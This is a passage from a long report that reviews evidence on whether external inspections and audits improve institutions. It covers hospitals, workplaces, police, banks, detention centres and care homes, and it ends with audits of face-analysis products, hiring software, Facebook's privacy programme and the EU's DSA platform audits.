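The Care Quality Commission (CQC) inspects hospitals in England. Castro-Avila, Bloor and Thompson (2019), in *The effect of external inspections on safety in acute hospitals*, studied all 155 acute trusts, the organisations that run general hospitals, from April 2012 to June 2016. They used an interrupted time series of falls that injured patients and of pressure ulcers. In one year the CQC inspected 66 trusts under a new regime and 46 under its previous one, so the researchers could compare the two regimes with each other and with no inspection.

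Falls and ulcers were already becoming less common before the CQC announced its inspections, both at trusts it later inspected and at those it did not. After the inspections, any earlier improvement slowed. The University of York's *Questions over external NHS inspections* reports that neither inspection regime was associated with fewer falls or ulcers, and that the uninspected trusts improved faster. One regime involved long visits and a large contribution from NHS staff, but the extra effort does not seem to have helped.

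The result does not prove that inspection made wards less safe. Staff record the falls and ulcers themselves and may record more after an inspection. The CQC may also have gone first to trusts that were about to run into trouble. But the slowdown fits Dunford's complaint that preparing for inspectors takes people away from their ordinary work. It is also consistent with the lower death rates that Barnett and colleagues found in American hospitals during inspection weeks, because alertness during a visit can disappear afterwards.

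Two kinds of harm are a narrow measure of a hospital, but a broader evaluation was hardly more encouraging. The King's Fund, a health think tank, examined the CQC's inspections and ratings of hospitals, mental health services, general practices and social care between 2015 and 2018. Its statistical analysis found only small and mixed effects, although staff described other kinds of influence.

General inspections of a whole hospital may be too broad to change specific practices on the wards. Norway's health inspectors instead examined how emergency departments across the country detected and treated sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *Effects of external inspections on sepsis detection and treatment*, Husabø, Nilsen and colleagues (2020) studied this programme by staggering the inspections in random order. They used the records of 7,407 patients to measure the care staff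 gave, and registries to measure length of stay and deaths within 30 days.

Measuring both is useful because staff can start antibiotics sooner without a detectable fall in deaths, especially when each hospital treats only a modest number of cases. The random order also kept inspectors from going first to the hospitals they were most worried about, a problem that may have affected the English study. If sepsis care was improving everywhere, it should also have improved at hospitals still awaiting inspection. But staff there could have responded early, as some Chinese power plants did, which would hide part of the effect.

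### Second and third inspections of workplaces

Ko, Mendeloff and Gray (2010), in *The role of inspection sequence in compliance*, analysed 549,398 OSHA inspections of manufacturing plants in 29 states between 1972 and 2006. Inspectors cited 28% to 48% fewer violations at a plant's second inspection than at its first, and the number changed little after that. This pattern appeared in all four periods they examined. Violations increased with the time between inspections, but only by about 15% over five years.

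One-time repairs could explain both the large first drop in violations and the flat line that follows. Suppose inspectors find 12 violations on their first visit. Five, such as a missing machine guard, need fixing only once, and seven, such as blocked exits, keep coming back. If the firm fixes all 12, inspectors find only the seven recurring violations on their second visit. The count falls by 42% and then stays at seven on every later visit. The surprise of a first inspection could have the same effect. Mendeloff and Gray (2005) describe a theory in which serious findings surprise managers into paying more attention to safety generally, and a penalty holds their attention. Managers are unlikely to be as surprised the second time.

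Some of the drop could be regression to the mean. OSHA inspects many plants after an accident or a complaint, when conditions may be unusually bad. Suppose a group of plants has 50% more violations than average at its first inspection, and only half of that excess reflects lasting differences between plants. At the next inspection, we would expect the group to have 25% more than average, a fall of 17% even if the inspectors had no effect. That would be between a third and 60% of the drop that Ko and colleagues found. They controlled for inspection type, industry, plant size and year, which should remove some of this bias but probably not all of it.

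The choice of sites can also hide improvement if OSHA returns sooner to the plants it worries about most. But the worst plants may have closed before OSHA could inspect them again, which would make the results of later inspections look better.

Inspectors' habits could matter as much as the choice of plants. An inspector on a return visit may check the earlier faults closely and the rest of the plant less thoroughly, or may overlook small failings at a firm that has made an effort. Either habit would reduce citations. *The re-occurrence of violations in occupational safety and health administration inspections* (Mendeloff, Gray and colleagues, 2021) started with serious violations of 91 common standards and followed the same plants through later inspections over ten years. The official count of repeat violations was low, but plants broke some standards again much more often than that count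 suggested.

Plants most often repeated violations of the standards that inspectors rated as more hazardous and of those that had led to larger first penalties. Mendeloff and colleagues pointed out that researchers know about a violation only when an inspector cites it, and inspectors may check the dangerous items more carefully. The pattern therefore isn't clear evidence that penalties don't work.

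Nobody can say exactly how much of the drop in citations reflects real improvement. The lottery studies showed that inspections make workplaces safer, but citations fell much more than injuries did. This larger drop probably combines real repairs, minor faults that rarely hurt anyone, luck and the inspectors' habits.

Ko and colleagues concluded that OSHA should probably favour plants it has never inspected and lengthen the two-year minimum between planned inspections. This is sensible advice for an agency that has never visited many of its workplaces, but it is of little use to a prison inspectorate, which has already visited every prison several times and has already had any gain from first visits.

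### When scrutiny ends

Puerto Rico's auditors work through its municipalities on a timetable, so the mayor's conduct doesn't affect whether a town's report comes out before or after an election. Bobonis, Cámara Fuertes and Schwabe (2016), in *Monitoring Corruptible Politicians*, found considerably less corruption in towns whose audits came before an election. But those towns were no less corrupt than the others in later audits, although their mayors were re-elected more often.

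The most likely explanation is that mayors behaved well while voters were about to learn what auditors had found, and relaxed after winning. Bobonis and colleagues concluded that the audits helped voters choose politicians who respond to scrutiny but remain corruptible. Voters may have re-elected mayors who were good at responding to audits because they mistook them for honest ones. This is a presence effect timed to the election rather than the inspector's visit. In Brazil, by contrast, Avis and colleagues found that some of the effect lasted, perhaps because mayors there could not predict the next audit and had to fear prosecution as well as losing elections.

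American police departments provide a harder case, because federal oversight lasts for years and then stops. Under a 1994 law, the Justice Department can require a department with a pattern of misconduct to reform under an independent monitor. Chanin (2014), in *On the Implementation of Pattern or Practice Police Reform*, examined five jurisdictions, including Pittsburgh, Detroit and Washington, D.C. All five eventually reached "substantial compliance" with their agreements.

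A police department can comply with an agreement without policing any better. Chanin's thesis, *Negotiated Justice?*, argues that the legal form of these agreements made departments and monitors focus only on meeting their terms. If a department wrote the required policy on force and trained every officer in it, the monitor would have to mark the task as done even if officers used as much force as before.

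In *Examining the Sustainability of Pattern or Practice Police Misconduct Reform*, Chanin tracked complaints, use of force and lawsuits in Pittsburgh, Washington and Cincinnati, and interviewed people involved, to see whether reforms lasted. Walker concludes in a later review that evaluations have generally found significant reforms, but also some erosion in certain departments, and cites Chanin's study for the erosion.

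Three departments are too few to explain why some reforms eroded, and a new chief or mayor can change a department as much as the end of oversight can. The statistics are also ambiguous. *Depolicing as Dissent Shirking* (Chanin and Sheats, 2018) starts from the theory that officials who dislike a reform may protest by doing less work. If police officers make fewer stops during oversight, complaints and use of force will fall even if officers treat the people they do stop no better. Both could then rise when the monitor leaves because officers are making more stops again.

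Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, offer clear evidence of what happens when scrutiny falls sharply. In the 1980s, the federal regulator of American thrifts moved one of its regional offices from Little Rock to Dallas. According to Bank Director's *When all the examiners left*, 37 of the 48 supervision staff left rather than move, and the 11 who remained were mostly low-level administrators. Two field agents had to cover almost 500 thrifts across 550,000 square miles.

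The rules did not change, so the move isolated the effect of supervision. Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, found that the affected thrifts made riskier loans, grew faster, relied more on low-quality capital and became more likely to fail. A regional boom or slump could have produced some of the same changes, but in their 2018 draft they report none of them at similar institutions in the area under a different supervisor.

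In 1986 the authorities sent in 250 supervisors and examiners from other districts for six weeks, according to slides by Kandrac and Schlusche. The extra risk-taking then stopped, according to the 2017 version of their study. Examiners could stop new risky lending but not undo the loans thrifts had already made. Thrift failures also cost more, partly because the short-staffed office was slower to close insolvent thrifts. A gap of about two years in supervision therefore caused damage that lasted after the examiners returned.

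The thrift case shows the effect of the threat of inspection, which comparisons of inspected and uninspected days usually miss. The thrifts seem to have learned little lasting caution from years of supervision, or at least not enough to resist the profits from risky lending.

### Why the results differ

The likelihood of a penalty helps to explain why schools that failed their inspection improved while the average inspected school did not. A Notice to Improve carries no fine, but a school that fails to improve can end up in special measures. Head teachers, who decide how the school responds, also put their careers at risk. Hussain, Scrutinio and Telhaj (2026) found that inspection ratings substantially affect head teachers' pay and how often they leave state schools. In hospitals, the penalty falls less directly on the staff who can prevent harm. A poor rating embarrasses the chief executive,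 but preventing pressure ulcers depends on nurses turning patients often enough during the night.

Publicity may add to the effect, though the evidence is weaker than people often assume. Allen and Burgess thought heads and governors probably cared most about the stigma of failure. They expected the stigma to be stronger, and the improvement greater, when a school was the only one in its area to fail, but the data did not show this. The test was not conclusive, because areas with many failing schools are also poorer and may be less able to improve. In Puerto Rico, publicity mattered when voters could act on it soon. Prisoners cannot choose another prison, and prison conditions rarely decide elections, so a damning report on a prison has no obvious readers with similar power to act on it.

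How often inspectors need to return depends partly on how easily an institution can undo its improvements. This may be why the thrifts relapsed within two years while violations in factories increased only slowly. Supervision beyond the minimum may also help. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* compared American banks that received more attention from supervisors with similar banks that received less. The more closely supervised banks held less risky loans and were less sensitive to downturns, without growing more slowly or earning less.

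An institution must also be able to act on the findings. Ofsted gives failing schools a Notice to Improve, instead of special measures, if it believes they can recover under their existing leaders. Allen and Burgess's estimates were slightly larger when they left out the roughly 250 worst failures, though the difference could be chance. They also found no clear difference in how schools responded when inspectors had specifically failed the head's leadership. Weak leaders may be able to respond, or few schools so close to the pass mark may have had truly weak leaders.

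Allen and Burgess recommended giving schools that can improve on their own several years to do so, because the alternatives cost much more. The early academies programme, which relaunched struggling schools with new managers and extra money, raised results by as much as 0.18 standard deviations but cost the public a considerable amount. Allen and Burgess did not claim that a failing grade alone would rescue the worst schools. Prisons like Woodhill, which got worse after an Urgent Notification and extra support, have more in common with schools in special measures than with schools that only just failed.

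## Interviews and public inquiries into what inspections miss

Researchers can compare records of exam results, hospital falls and bank failures, but staff who hit someone in a locked room usually leave no record or write a misleading one. Most of what is known about that kind of harm comes from interviews, reviews and public inquiries held after someone other than an inspector exposes it.

### Brook House

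In November 2016 HM Inspectorate of Prisons inspected Brook House, an immigration removal centre near Gatwick Airport that the security company G4S ran for the Home Office. It rated the centre reasonably good on all four tests. The next year Callum Tulley, an officer there, filmed undercover for the BBC's *Panorama*, which showed officers mistreating detained people while colleagues who knew said nothing.

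In *HM Inspectorate of Prisons*, a chapter of the Brook House Inquiry's September 2023 report, the chair concluded that the 2016 inspection had been too positive in places and had not properly reflected what detained people told inspectors. In the inspectors' own survey, 37% of people said they felt unsafe, 22 said staff had insulted or assaulted them, and four said staff had physically abused them. Inspectors made no recommendation about how unsafe people felt because the figure was normal for a removal centre, which is reassuring only if the other centres are safe.

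Inspectors left out much of this evidence because of a rule called triangulation, under which they look for at least two other sources to support each piece. The five possible sources are observation, surveys, conversations with detained people, conversations with staff and outside organisations, and documents. The Strategic Public Law Clinic objected that three of the five are institutional. If an officer assaults someone in a cell, and his colleagues deny it and the paperwork is in order, the only evidence left is the victim's account, which inspectors who follow the rule strictly will leave out.

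A rule like this protects staff from false allegations, but it treats each allegation separately. If each of the four people who reported physical abuse was as likely to be wrong as right, and their reports were independent, the chance that all four were wrong would be one in 16. Even if each report had only a one in four chance of being true, the chance that at least one was true would be 68%. Inspectors could not have proved any single allegation, but they had good reason to suspect that staff were hurting people.

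The inspectors also missed gaps in the records. They called the centre's oversight of the use of force very good, although the Inquiry saw no evidence that G4S was holding the regular meetings at which managers should have scrutinised it. They did not mention that health care staff had filed no reports on people at risk of suicide, which they pointed out only in their 2019 report on the centre. Their visit also came at a favourable time, because staff from nearby Tinsley House, which had closed for refurbishment, were temporarily working at Brook House.

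The centre's Independent Monitoring Board missed the abuse too, although its volunteers could enter any area at any time. The chair of the Brook House Inquiry found in *Inspection and monitoring* that many detained people did not know about the board and that some did not think it was independent. Members raised concerns often, but they did not challenge G4S or the Home Office enough. The board asked the Home Office for detailed figures on the health care reports but did not get them.

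After the broadcast, the Inspectorate changed how it inspects removal centres. It offered everyone a private interview and asked charities to encourage detained people to talk to inspectors. It also sends all staff a confidential survey, according to HM Inspectorate of Prisons' *Statement on publication of the final report of the Brook House Inquiry* (2023). The new method caused "considerable unease" in the Home Office, which one inspector attributed to fear of more critical findings. A 2020 review kept the method despite the extra cost.

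The 2019 inspection of Brook House suggests that private interviews are not enough. Nobody reported an assault in the interviews, but at least four people did in the anonymous survey, as in 2016. Inspectors wrote that they had found no evidence of an abusive culture. Hindpal Singh Bhui, who gave evidence for the Inspectorate, said inspectors could not follow up anonymous answers. People may have been willing to write down what they would not tell a stranger in person, or some may have misread the question. Bhui suggested that future reports might set out what detained people said and explain whether inspectors agreed, which the chair thought would be a huge improvement.

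The Brook House Inquiry recommended that inspectors and monitoring boards collect more evidence from detained people, their supporters and staff, including between visits. HM Inspectorate of Prisons responded in *Brook House Inquiry final report* (2024) and returned to the centre in July 2025 for a follow-up review, published as *Independent review of progress at Brook House Immigration Removal Centre* (2025).

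### Whorlton Hall

Whorlton Hall was a 17-bed private hospital in County Durham for adults with learning disabilities and autism. The Care Quality Commission inspected it seven times between 2015 and 2019, according to the BBC's *Whorlton Hall abuse*. In May 2019 *Panorama* broadcast secret footage of staff taunting and threatening patients. Six staff members joked about having hurt patients, according to The Independent's *NHS and care regulator missed care home abuse of vulnerable patients*. A jury convicted four support workers of ill-treatment, according to the Challenging Behaviour Foundation's *Whorlton Hall trial concludes*.

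In 2015 a Commission inspector, Barry Stanley-Wilkinson, drafted a report in which patients accused staff of bullying. The Commission did not publish it, even after his internal complaint led to a recommendation to do so. Instead, a new team inspected the hospital in March 2016 and rated it good. The Joint Committee on Human Rights took evidence on the case for *Detention of children and young people with learning disabilities and/or autism* (2019), and its chair, Harriet Harman, accused the Commission of suppressing the report and replacing it with a whitewash.

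Ian Trenholm, the Commission's chief executive, disputed this. The draft also recorded that patients spoke well of staff, and it rated the hospital as requiring improvement rather than inadequate, the grade for an unsafe service. Stanley-Wilkinson had also taken 16 weeks to write the first draft, which is slow for someone who believed that patients were in danger. The independent reviewer David Noble partly agreed with each side. According to the Care Quality Commission's *CQC publishes independent review into its regulation of Whorlton Hall*, he found that withholding the report was wrong, but that there was no evidence at the time that staff were abusing patients. Publication might have made inspectors more suspicious in later years, but nobody can say that it would have stopped the abuse.

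In March 2018 inspectors visited the hospital after a whistleblower raised concerns. According to the Care Quality Commission's *Statement on Panorama* (2019), staff sometimes worked 24-hour shifts and agency workers lacked proper training. The hospital was in breach of two regulations, but it kept its "good" rating because the Commission did not change ratings after partial inspections at the time. Harman suggested that such a rating was worse than no rating, because it protected the abusers. Trenholm replied that the bodies that pay for places will use a hospital rated "requires improvement" and are put off only by an "inadequate" rating. If he was right, the outdated rating probably changed few placements, though it could still have reassured families and the company's managers.

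### Why a short visit misses hidden abuse

Dozens of outside professionals went into Whorlton Hall in the 18 months before the broadcast, and none noticed the abuse. The BBC counted at least 100 official visits in the year before it came to light. If the abuse went on all year and each visit had a 3% chance of uncovering it, 100 visits would have uncovered it about 95% of the time. The chance per visit was therefore probably tiny, though many of these visitors had come for other reasons.

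In the deterrence condition, *p* is the chance of a visit multiplied by the chance that the inspector notices the violation. If inspectors almost never notice violations, doubling the number of visits or the penalty adds almost no deterrence.

Staff can hide abuse from an inspector by stopping it for an afternoon, but a home that is short of nurses has to pay for extra shifts to look better staffed. Glynis Murphy, a clinical psychologist whom the Commission asked to review its work at Whorlton Hall, found that a small group of staff had deliberately misled inspectors. She thought in hindsight that unannounced visits, especially in the evenings and at weekends, might have helped. Managers had twice moved two suspected ringleaders elsewhere for months at a time, and staff said the hospital improved while the two were away. An inspector visiting during those months would have seen better conditions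 than patients usually experienced.

The chair of the Brook House inquiry could not decide whether the centre had made itself look better than it was for inspectors. Tulley and a former manager, Nathan Ward, said senior managers did extensive work after the first week of an inspection to get the best result, including misrepresenting staffing levels. Ben Saunders, who ran the centre, said G4S presented itself well but took no artificial steps. Singh Bhui said inspectors allowed for such preparation and would hear if things had changed only in the past few days.

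Residents often have good reasons to keep quiet. People in immigration detention feared that a complaint would harm their case, and many needed an interpreter. At Whorlton Hall some patients could barely communicate, and there were suggestions that staff pressed those who complained to withdraw their complaints. The patients inspectors spoke to in 2018 said they felt safe. Many lived far from their families, who might otherwise have noticed a change in them.

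Murphy's review of international research found that abuse often comes to light because a resident, or sometimes a relative or a member of staff, tells someone. Inspectors therefore depend on people whom abusive staff can intimidate. Some of the changes that Murphy thought might have exposed the abuse would make inspectors less dependent on such people. The Challenging Behaviour Foundation's *CQC Releases Independent Review into Whorlton Hall by Prof. Glynis Murphy* mentions interviews with short-term staff who had since left and had less to fear from their old colleagues. Murphy also suggested cameras, including covert ones. Staff would find it harder to hide abuse from cameras than from a visitor, but the cameras would also film vulnerable people in their own living space.

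### Good paperwork and ritual compliance

Abusive staff also benefit when inspectors rely on documents. Murphy's second report found that the Care Quality Commission had become too driven by process and sometimes missed unhealthy cultures in places whose paperwork seemed adequate, according to a summary by the law firm Mills & Reeve, *CQC inspections and regulation of Whorlton Hall* (2022). Her first review had found that the Commission followed its own procedures at Whorlton Hall, according to the Commission's announcement of the review. The inspectors could therefore have done everything their manual required and still missed the abuse.

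She proposed judging services more on what happens to the people in them. She recommended that no service get a "good" rating if it often restrained or secluded people, or if it could not show how it supported whistleblowers. The first test would be hard to pass with paperwork alone if staff recorded restraint honestly, but it would also give them a reason to record less of it.

Institutions can comply ritually without lying. In 2016 inspectors watched videos of officers at Brook House using unnecessary and excessive force, and recommended that all force should be necessary and proportionate. G4S replied that force was used only when it was necessary and proportionate. The inspectors had recommended a principle instead of a change, so G4S could respond by restating the principle.

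Singh Bhui told the Inquiry that many parts of the centre's action plan seemed aimed more at managing the Inspectorate than at improving conditions. Inspectors had raised problems such as dirty toilets and poor ventilation at every inspection since 2010. By the 2022 inspection, the centre had achieved one of the 12 main recommendations from 2019 and partly achieved three.

### Silicon Valley Bank

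By contrast, supervisors of Silicon Valley Bank in California knew about many of its weaknesses and wrote them down. The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term securities, which lost value as interest rates rose. Its parent company had about $212 billion in assets in March 2023. Depositors withdrew over $40 billion on 9 March, and the bank failed the next day.

The Federal Reserve, Silicon Valley Bank's main federal supervisor, reviewed its own work within seven weeks of the bank's failure. The review's *Executive Summary* reports that the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar firms. The Fed's list of these findings gives the date of each and whether it required immediate attention.

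| Subject | Open findings | Requiring immediate attention | Open for more than a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance and controls | 20 | 10 | 7 |
| Liquidity (access to cash) | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Capital | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Money laundering controls | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Five of the 12 findings that required immediate attention had been open for more than 16 months. The bank's directors often treated them as "a compliance exercise", according to the review. Managers' pay depended on short-term earnings and share returns, with no measure of risk, so they gained little by fixing the problems. When the bank broke its own limit on interest rate risk in April 2022, it changed the assumptions in its model instead of reducing the risk.

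Supervisors probably found more problems because they looked harder. Their team had grown from about eight people to 20 in 2021, and 16 of the 31 findings were less than a year old, so the length of the list does not prove that the bank ignored its supervisors. Thirteen findings concerned computer systems, data or information security, and only one concerned interest rate risk. Supervisors had noticed weaknesses in that area in the 2020, 2021 and 2022 examinations but mentioned them only as advice until November 2022, when they issued a formal finding less than four months before the bank failed.

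Supervisors also put off penalties. They spent more than seven months drafting an enforcement agreement, and the bank failed before they delivered it. In 2021 they had dropped another planned agreement, on the bank's information technology, because they thought policymakers would not pursue it. They had rated the bank's management satisfactory every year from 2017 to 2021. When a new team found serious liquidity problems in late 2021, it doubted whether it could reasonably lower a rating that was only months old. Staff told the Federal Reserve's reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting, though this was not a written policy.

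Every year, staff at the Fed's Board in Washington also rate the supervision that each regional Reserve Bank carries out. From 2019 to 2022 they gave the San Francisco bank one of the top two grades for both of its relevant programmes, and in 2022 they praised the "superior ability" of the team supervising Silicon Valley Bank. They presumably saw well-planned examinations and thorough files, but, as with the Commission's procedures at Whorlton Hall, good supervisory practice did not guarantee that anyone would act in time.

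### Examiners who work inside the bank

Keeping examiners on site all the time is a natural remedy for what occasional visits miss, and large American banks have had such examiners for years. After the 2008 financial crisis, William Dudley, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out what had gone wrong with its supervision of banks. Beim's team interviewed New York Fed staff and reported in 2009.

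The New York Fed supervisors whom Beim's team interviewed had been close enough to the banks to see problems, but many had been reluctant to press for changes. PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014) quotes the finding that supervisors "paid excessive deference to banks" and so were less aggressive in looking for problems and following them up. One supervisor told the team that "within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in", referring to regulatory capture, in which firms come to dominate their supervisors. Beim said that senior officials asked him to remove this remark, without giving a reason, and that he refused.

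CU Times' *Fed to blame for 2008 financial crisis* (2014) reports that some interviewees blamed a lack of seniority, training and confidence among the managers responsible for dealing with each bank. Resident examiners also have to ask the same bank managers for documents every week, so a harsh finding can make the next month's work harder, while a visiting inspector can leave. Both explanations may be true, but inexperience is easier to fix, by sending more senior people.

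According to Common Dreams' *Inside the New York Fed* (2014), Beim also described managers who decided by consensus and put findings through layers of vetting that weakened them, and examiners who were afraid to contradict their superiors. Hypothetically, if five managers each had to approve a severe finding, and each approved it unchanged 80% of the time, only about a third of severe findings would reach the bank as the examiner wrote them, even though no single manager was especially lenient.

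Hockett (2014), a law professor who had worked in the New York Fed's legal department, told a Senate hearing of possible shortcomings in how the New York Fed had carried out recommendations like Beim's. Fourteen years after Beim's report, the Fed's reviewers found the same problem outside New York when they criticised another Reserve Bank's supervision of Silicon Valley Bank for relying on consensus and gathering evidence for too long.

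Examiners who defer to a bank may still restrain it. In one study, thrifts took more risks after most of their examiners had left, though the study did not measure deference. Closer supervision might have brought larger gains if the examiners had been more independent, or the examiners might have needed some of the banks' goodwill to learn anything.

### What inquiries cannot tell

All these accounts begin with a disaster, which distorts them. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 institutions conceal abuse, and that nine in ten have tidy records whether or not they conceal abuse. An inquiry into the 20 would find tidy records in 18 and might conclude that inspectors should distrust tidy records. But 882 of the other 980 would have them too, so inspectors who followed that advice would suspect 900 institutions. To find out which warning signs are useful, researchers would have to look for them in good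 institutions as well. According to the Care Quality Commission, Murphy recommended testing whether a questionnaire on the culture of group homes helps inspectors recognise closed cultures, which is a step towards this.

Public inquiries examine abuse that inspectors failed to stop, so they show how inspection can fail but are weak evidence of how often it does. The Care Quality Commission said in 2019 that over three years it had put seven hospitals for people with learning disabilities or autism into special measures, and that three of them had closed. This may have spared some patients treatment like that at Whorlton Hall.

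The witnesses also had reasons to shape their stories, since G4S managers and the Commission's executives were defending their conduct and whistleblowers were defending their decision to speak. Admissions that hurt the speaker are more convincing. For example, Singh Bhui accepted that his inspectors should have concluded in 2016 that detained people lacked faith in the complaints system, and the Home Office admitted having once had too few staff in removal centres to make sure that contractors carried out recommendations.

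Reviewers can have interests too. The Commission ordered the reviews of its own work, though Noble and Murphy both criticised the Commission. The Fed's staff reviewed the Fed in 2023 and partly blamed looser rules and a less assertive approach under earlier leaders. American Banker's *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure* reports that Michelle Bowman, now the Fed's vice chair for supervision, has long objected to that account. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* announces a new inquiry and describes the earlier one as rushed and limited in scope.

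The new reviewer's independence is also in dispute. In a letter on the Senate Banking Committee (2026) website, senators complained that the consulting firm Bowman had hired appeared to have close ties to Randal Quarles. He designed the 2019 loosening of the rules, and Bowman voted for his changes. In July 2026 another letter from the Senate Banking Committee (2026) cited a report that the firm had asked for more time. The Fed's inspector general, whose office is separate from the supervisors, had already published its own review in September 2023. The Fed OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) recommended guidance that would make supervisors of large banks assess future risks as well as current financial indicators.

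## What audits of AI and online services have changed so far

Auditors of AI and online services have rarely measured the same thing twice. Researchers retested face-analysis products in 2018, and the yearly audits of large platforms under the European Union's Digital Services Act now allow some comparison between rounds. New York City requires yearly audits of hiring software, but nobody appears to have published a comparison of results from year to year. Accountants assessed Facebook's privacy programme every two years, but they largely assessed the company's own account of it. Government institutes often test new AI models, but usually a different model each time.

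### Face-analysis products

Gender Shades, an audit published in early 2018, tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii that label a face as male or female. It used photographs of members of parliament to compare error rates by sex and skin colour. The researchers didn't need the companies' cooperation, because any customer could send photographs to the products over the internet. All three products had the highest error rate for darker-skinned women.

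Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, ran the same photographs through the products again in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, and the overall error rate by 5.7 to 8.3 points.

The second audit also covered two companies that the first had not. Amazon's product mislabelled 31.4% of the darker-skinned women and Kairos's mislabelled 22.5%. This suggests that publicly naming the other three companies had prompted them to improve. But there were no earlier results for Amazon or Kairos on these photographs, so the study cannot show directly how much either had changed.

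If Amazon had improved by as much as the named companies, its earlier error rate for darker-skinned women would have been between 49% and 62%. Random guessing would give 50%, so Amazon almost certainly hadn't improved that much. Kairos would have started at between 40% and 53%, which is unlikely but more plausible.

The companies also knew exactly which test they had failed, so they could have tuned their products to posed portraits of politicians without improving them as much on blurred or badly lit faces. Some may already have been planning new versions, but it is unlikely that all three fixed the same weakness within seven months by chance.

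The auditors could not fine anyone, so publicity seems to have been the main reason the companies improved their products. It probably had more effect here than in prisons because the companies' customers could buy from someone else. The companies could also fix the problem themselves, and once a product can handle more kinds of faces, no one has to keep working to maintain the improvement.

These results don't show whether the gains lasted. Raji and Buolamwini republished the study as *Actionable Auditing Revisited* (2023), but the products they tested have long since been replaced. Running the same photographs through current products would show whether the named companies have kept their lead, although the photographs could easily be in training data by now.

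### Hiring software in New York

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. Employers who use it must commission an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The main measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If the software selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor one and keep using the software.

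According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the city's rules let auditors decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The law also lets them leave out some historical data, such as data from a particular period, as long as they disclose the omission.

The choice of which data to include can reverse an audit's result. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply in each half of a year. The software selects 15 women and 40 men in the first half, and 45 women and 40 men in the second. Over the whole year, women's selection rate is 0.75 times men's. An auditor who left out the first half would report that men's rate was 0.89 times women's.

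Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, analysed audits made under the law. They warned other cities about problems including data quality and the range of demographic groups covered. Their company sells software for these audits, so it has an interest in stricter standards, but it also has direct experience of the work.

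The first serious check was on the enforcement agency, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. In December 2025, auditors for the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). They found that the department struggled to identify breaches when employers had not disclosed their use of AI or posted an audit, according to the comptroller's announcement, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. Employers who ignored the law were therefore harder to catch than those who tried to comply but did it badly.

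*NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide, reports that the state auditors reviewed 32 companies the department had already looked at and found 17 possible breaches, while the department had found one. If all 17 were real breaches, the department caught about one in 17. Under the deterrence condition, the penalty would then have to be about 17 times what an employer saved by ignoring the law, and higher still for employers the department never reviewed.

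According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the department has agreed to adopt most of the recommendations. Prison managers in England also agree to most recommendations but carry out fewer than half. A second state audit, covering another set of companies, would be stronger evidence of improvement than the department's promise if it found that the department had missed fewer breaches.

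In 2023, the comptroller's auditors reviewing city agencies' use of AI found that the city lacked "an effective AI governance framework", according to City & State (2023). A later audit, covered by City & State (2026), pointed to the city's reliance on agencies to report their own AI tools. A city spokesman responded that the city's latest annual report listed a record number of tools. The increase could reflect more honest reporting or simply more tools.

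### Facebook's privacy assessments

A 2012 order from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required Facebook to have an outside assessor examine its privacy programme after 180 days and then every two years. Facebook chose the accounting firm PwC, according to the Daily Herald, although the FTC was supposed to approve and monitor the process.

The assessments became public in redacted form only after a campaign group, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), requested them. They show that the assessor was asked to do little. PwC (2018) stated in its report on the two years to February 2017 that it had examined "Management's Assertion" that Facebook had a comprehensive privacy programme. For the previous report, PwC had relied on inquiry, observation and inspection. An assessor can do all of this properly without learning what an outside company did with users' data after collecting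 it.

PwC concluded in 2017 that Facebook's privacy controls were working with "sufficient effectiveness". But by then the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had already harvested the personal data of 87 million users, as EPIC (2018) pointed out. The harvesting ran from 2014 to 2016, according to EPIC's account of its case, so it overlapped with two of PwC's reporting periods.

Facebook had known about the misuse since late 2015. MIT Technology Review's *A 2017 data audit said Facebook’s practices were A-OK* noted that nobody outside the two companies knew whether Facebook had told PwC. If it hadn't, the assessment depended on Facebook's own candour. If it had, PwC gave a clean opinion despite knowing about one of the largest misuses of personal data in Facebook's history.

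In 2019, after the scandal, PwC faulted Facebook's protection of user privacy, according to The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy*. The opinion was harsher than the earlier one, more likely because PwC looked harder, or felt freer to criticise, once the public knew what had happened than because Facebook's privacy controls had got worse. The assessments took place on schedule, but they are very weak evidence of whether Facebook's conduct changed. As at Brook House and Whorlton Hall, someone other than the inspectors exposed the problems.

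### Large platforms under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each must pay for an independent audit every year, as Google (2025) explains in its published reply to its auditor. The platform must give the auditor access to relevant data and premises. For each legal duty, the auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If an opinion is not fully positive, the auditor must recommend changes, according to DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025), and the platform publishes a report on how it will respond. This process resembles the inspection reports and action plans of English prisons, but with a full audit every year.

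The first audit reports came out at the end of 2024 and the second a year later. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the two. KPMG audits some of these platforms, so it has an interest in the system looking useful, but it reports bad results as well as good ones.

| Duty | Negative opinions, 2024 | Negative opinions, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All duties together | 11% | 6% |
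| Telling users why their content was restricted | 26% | 5% |
| Processing reports of illegal content | 36% | 14% |
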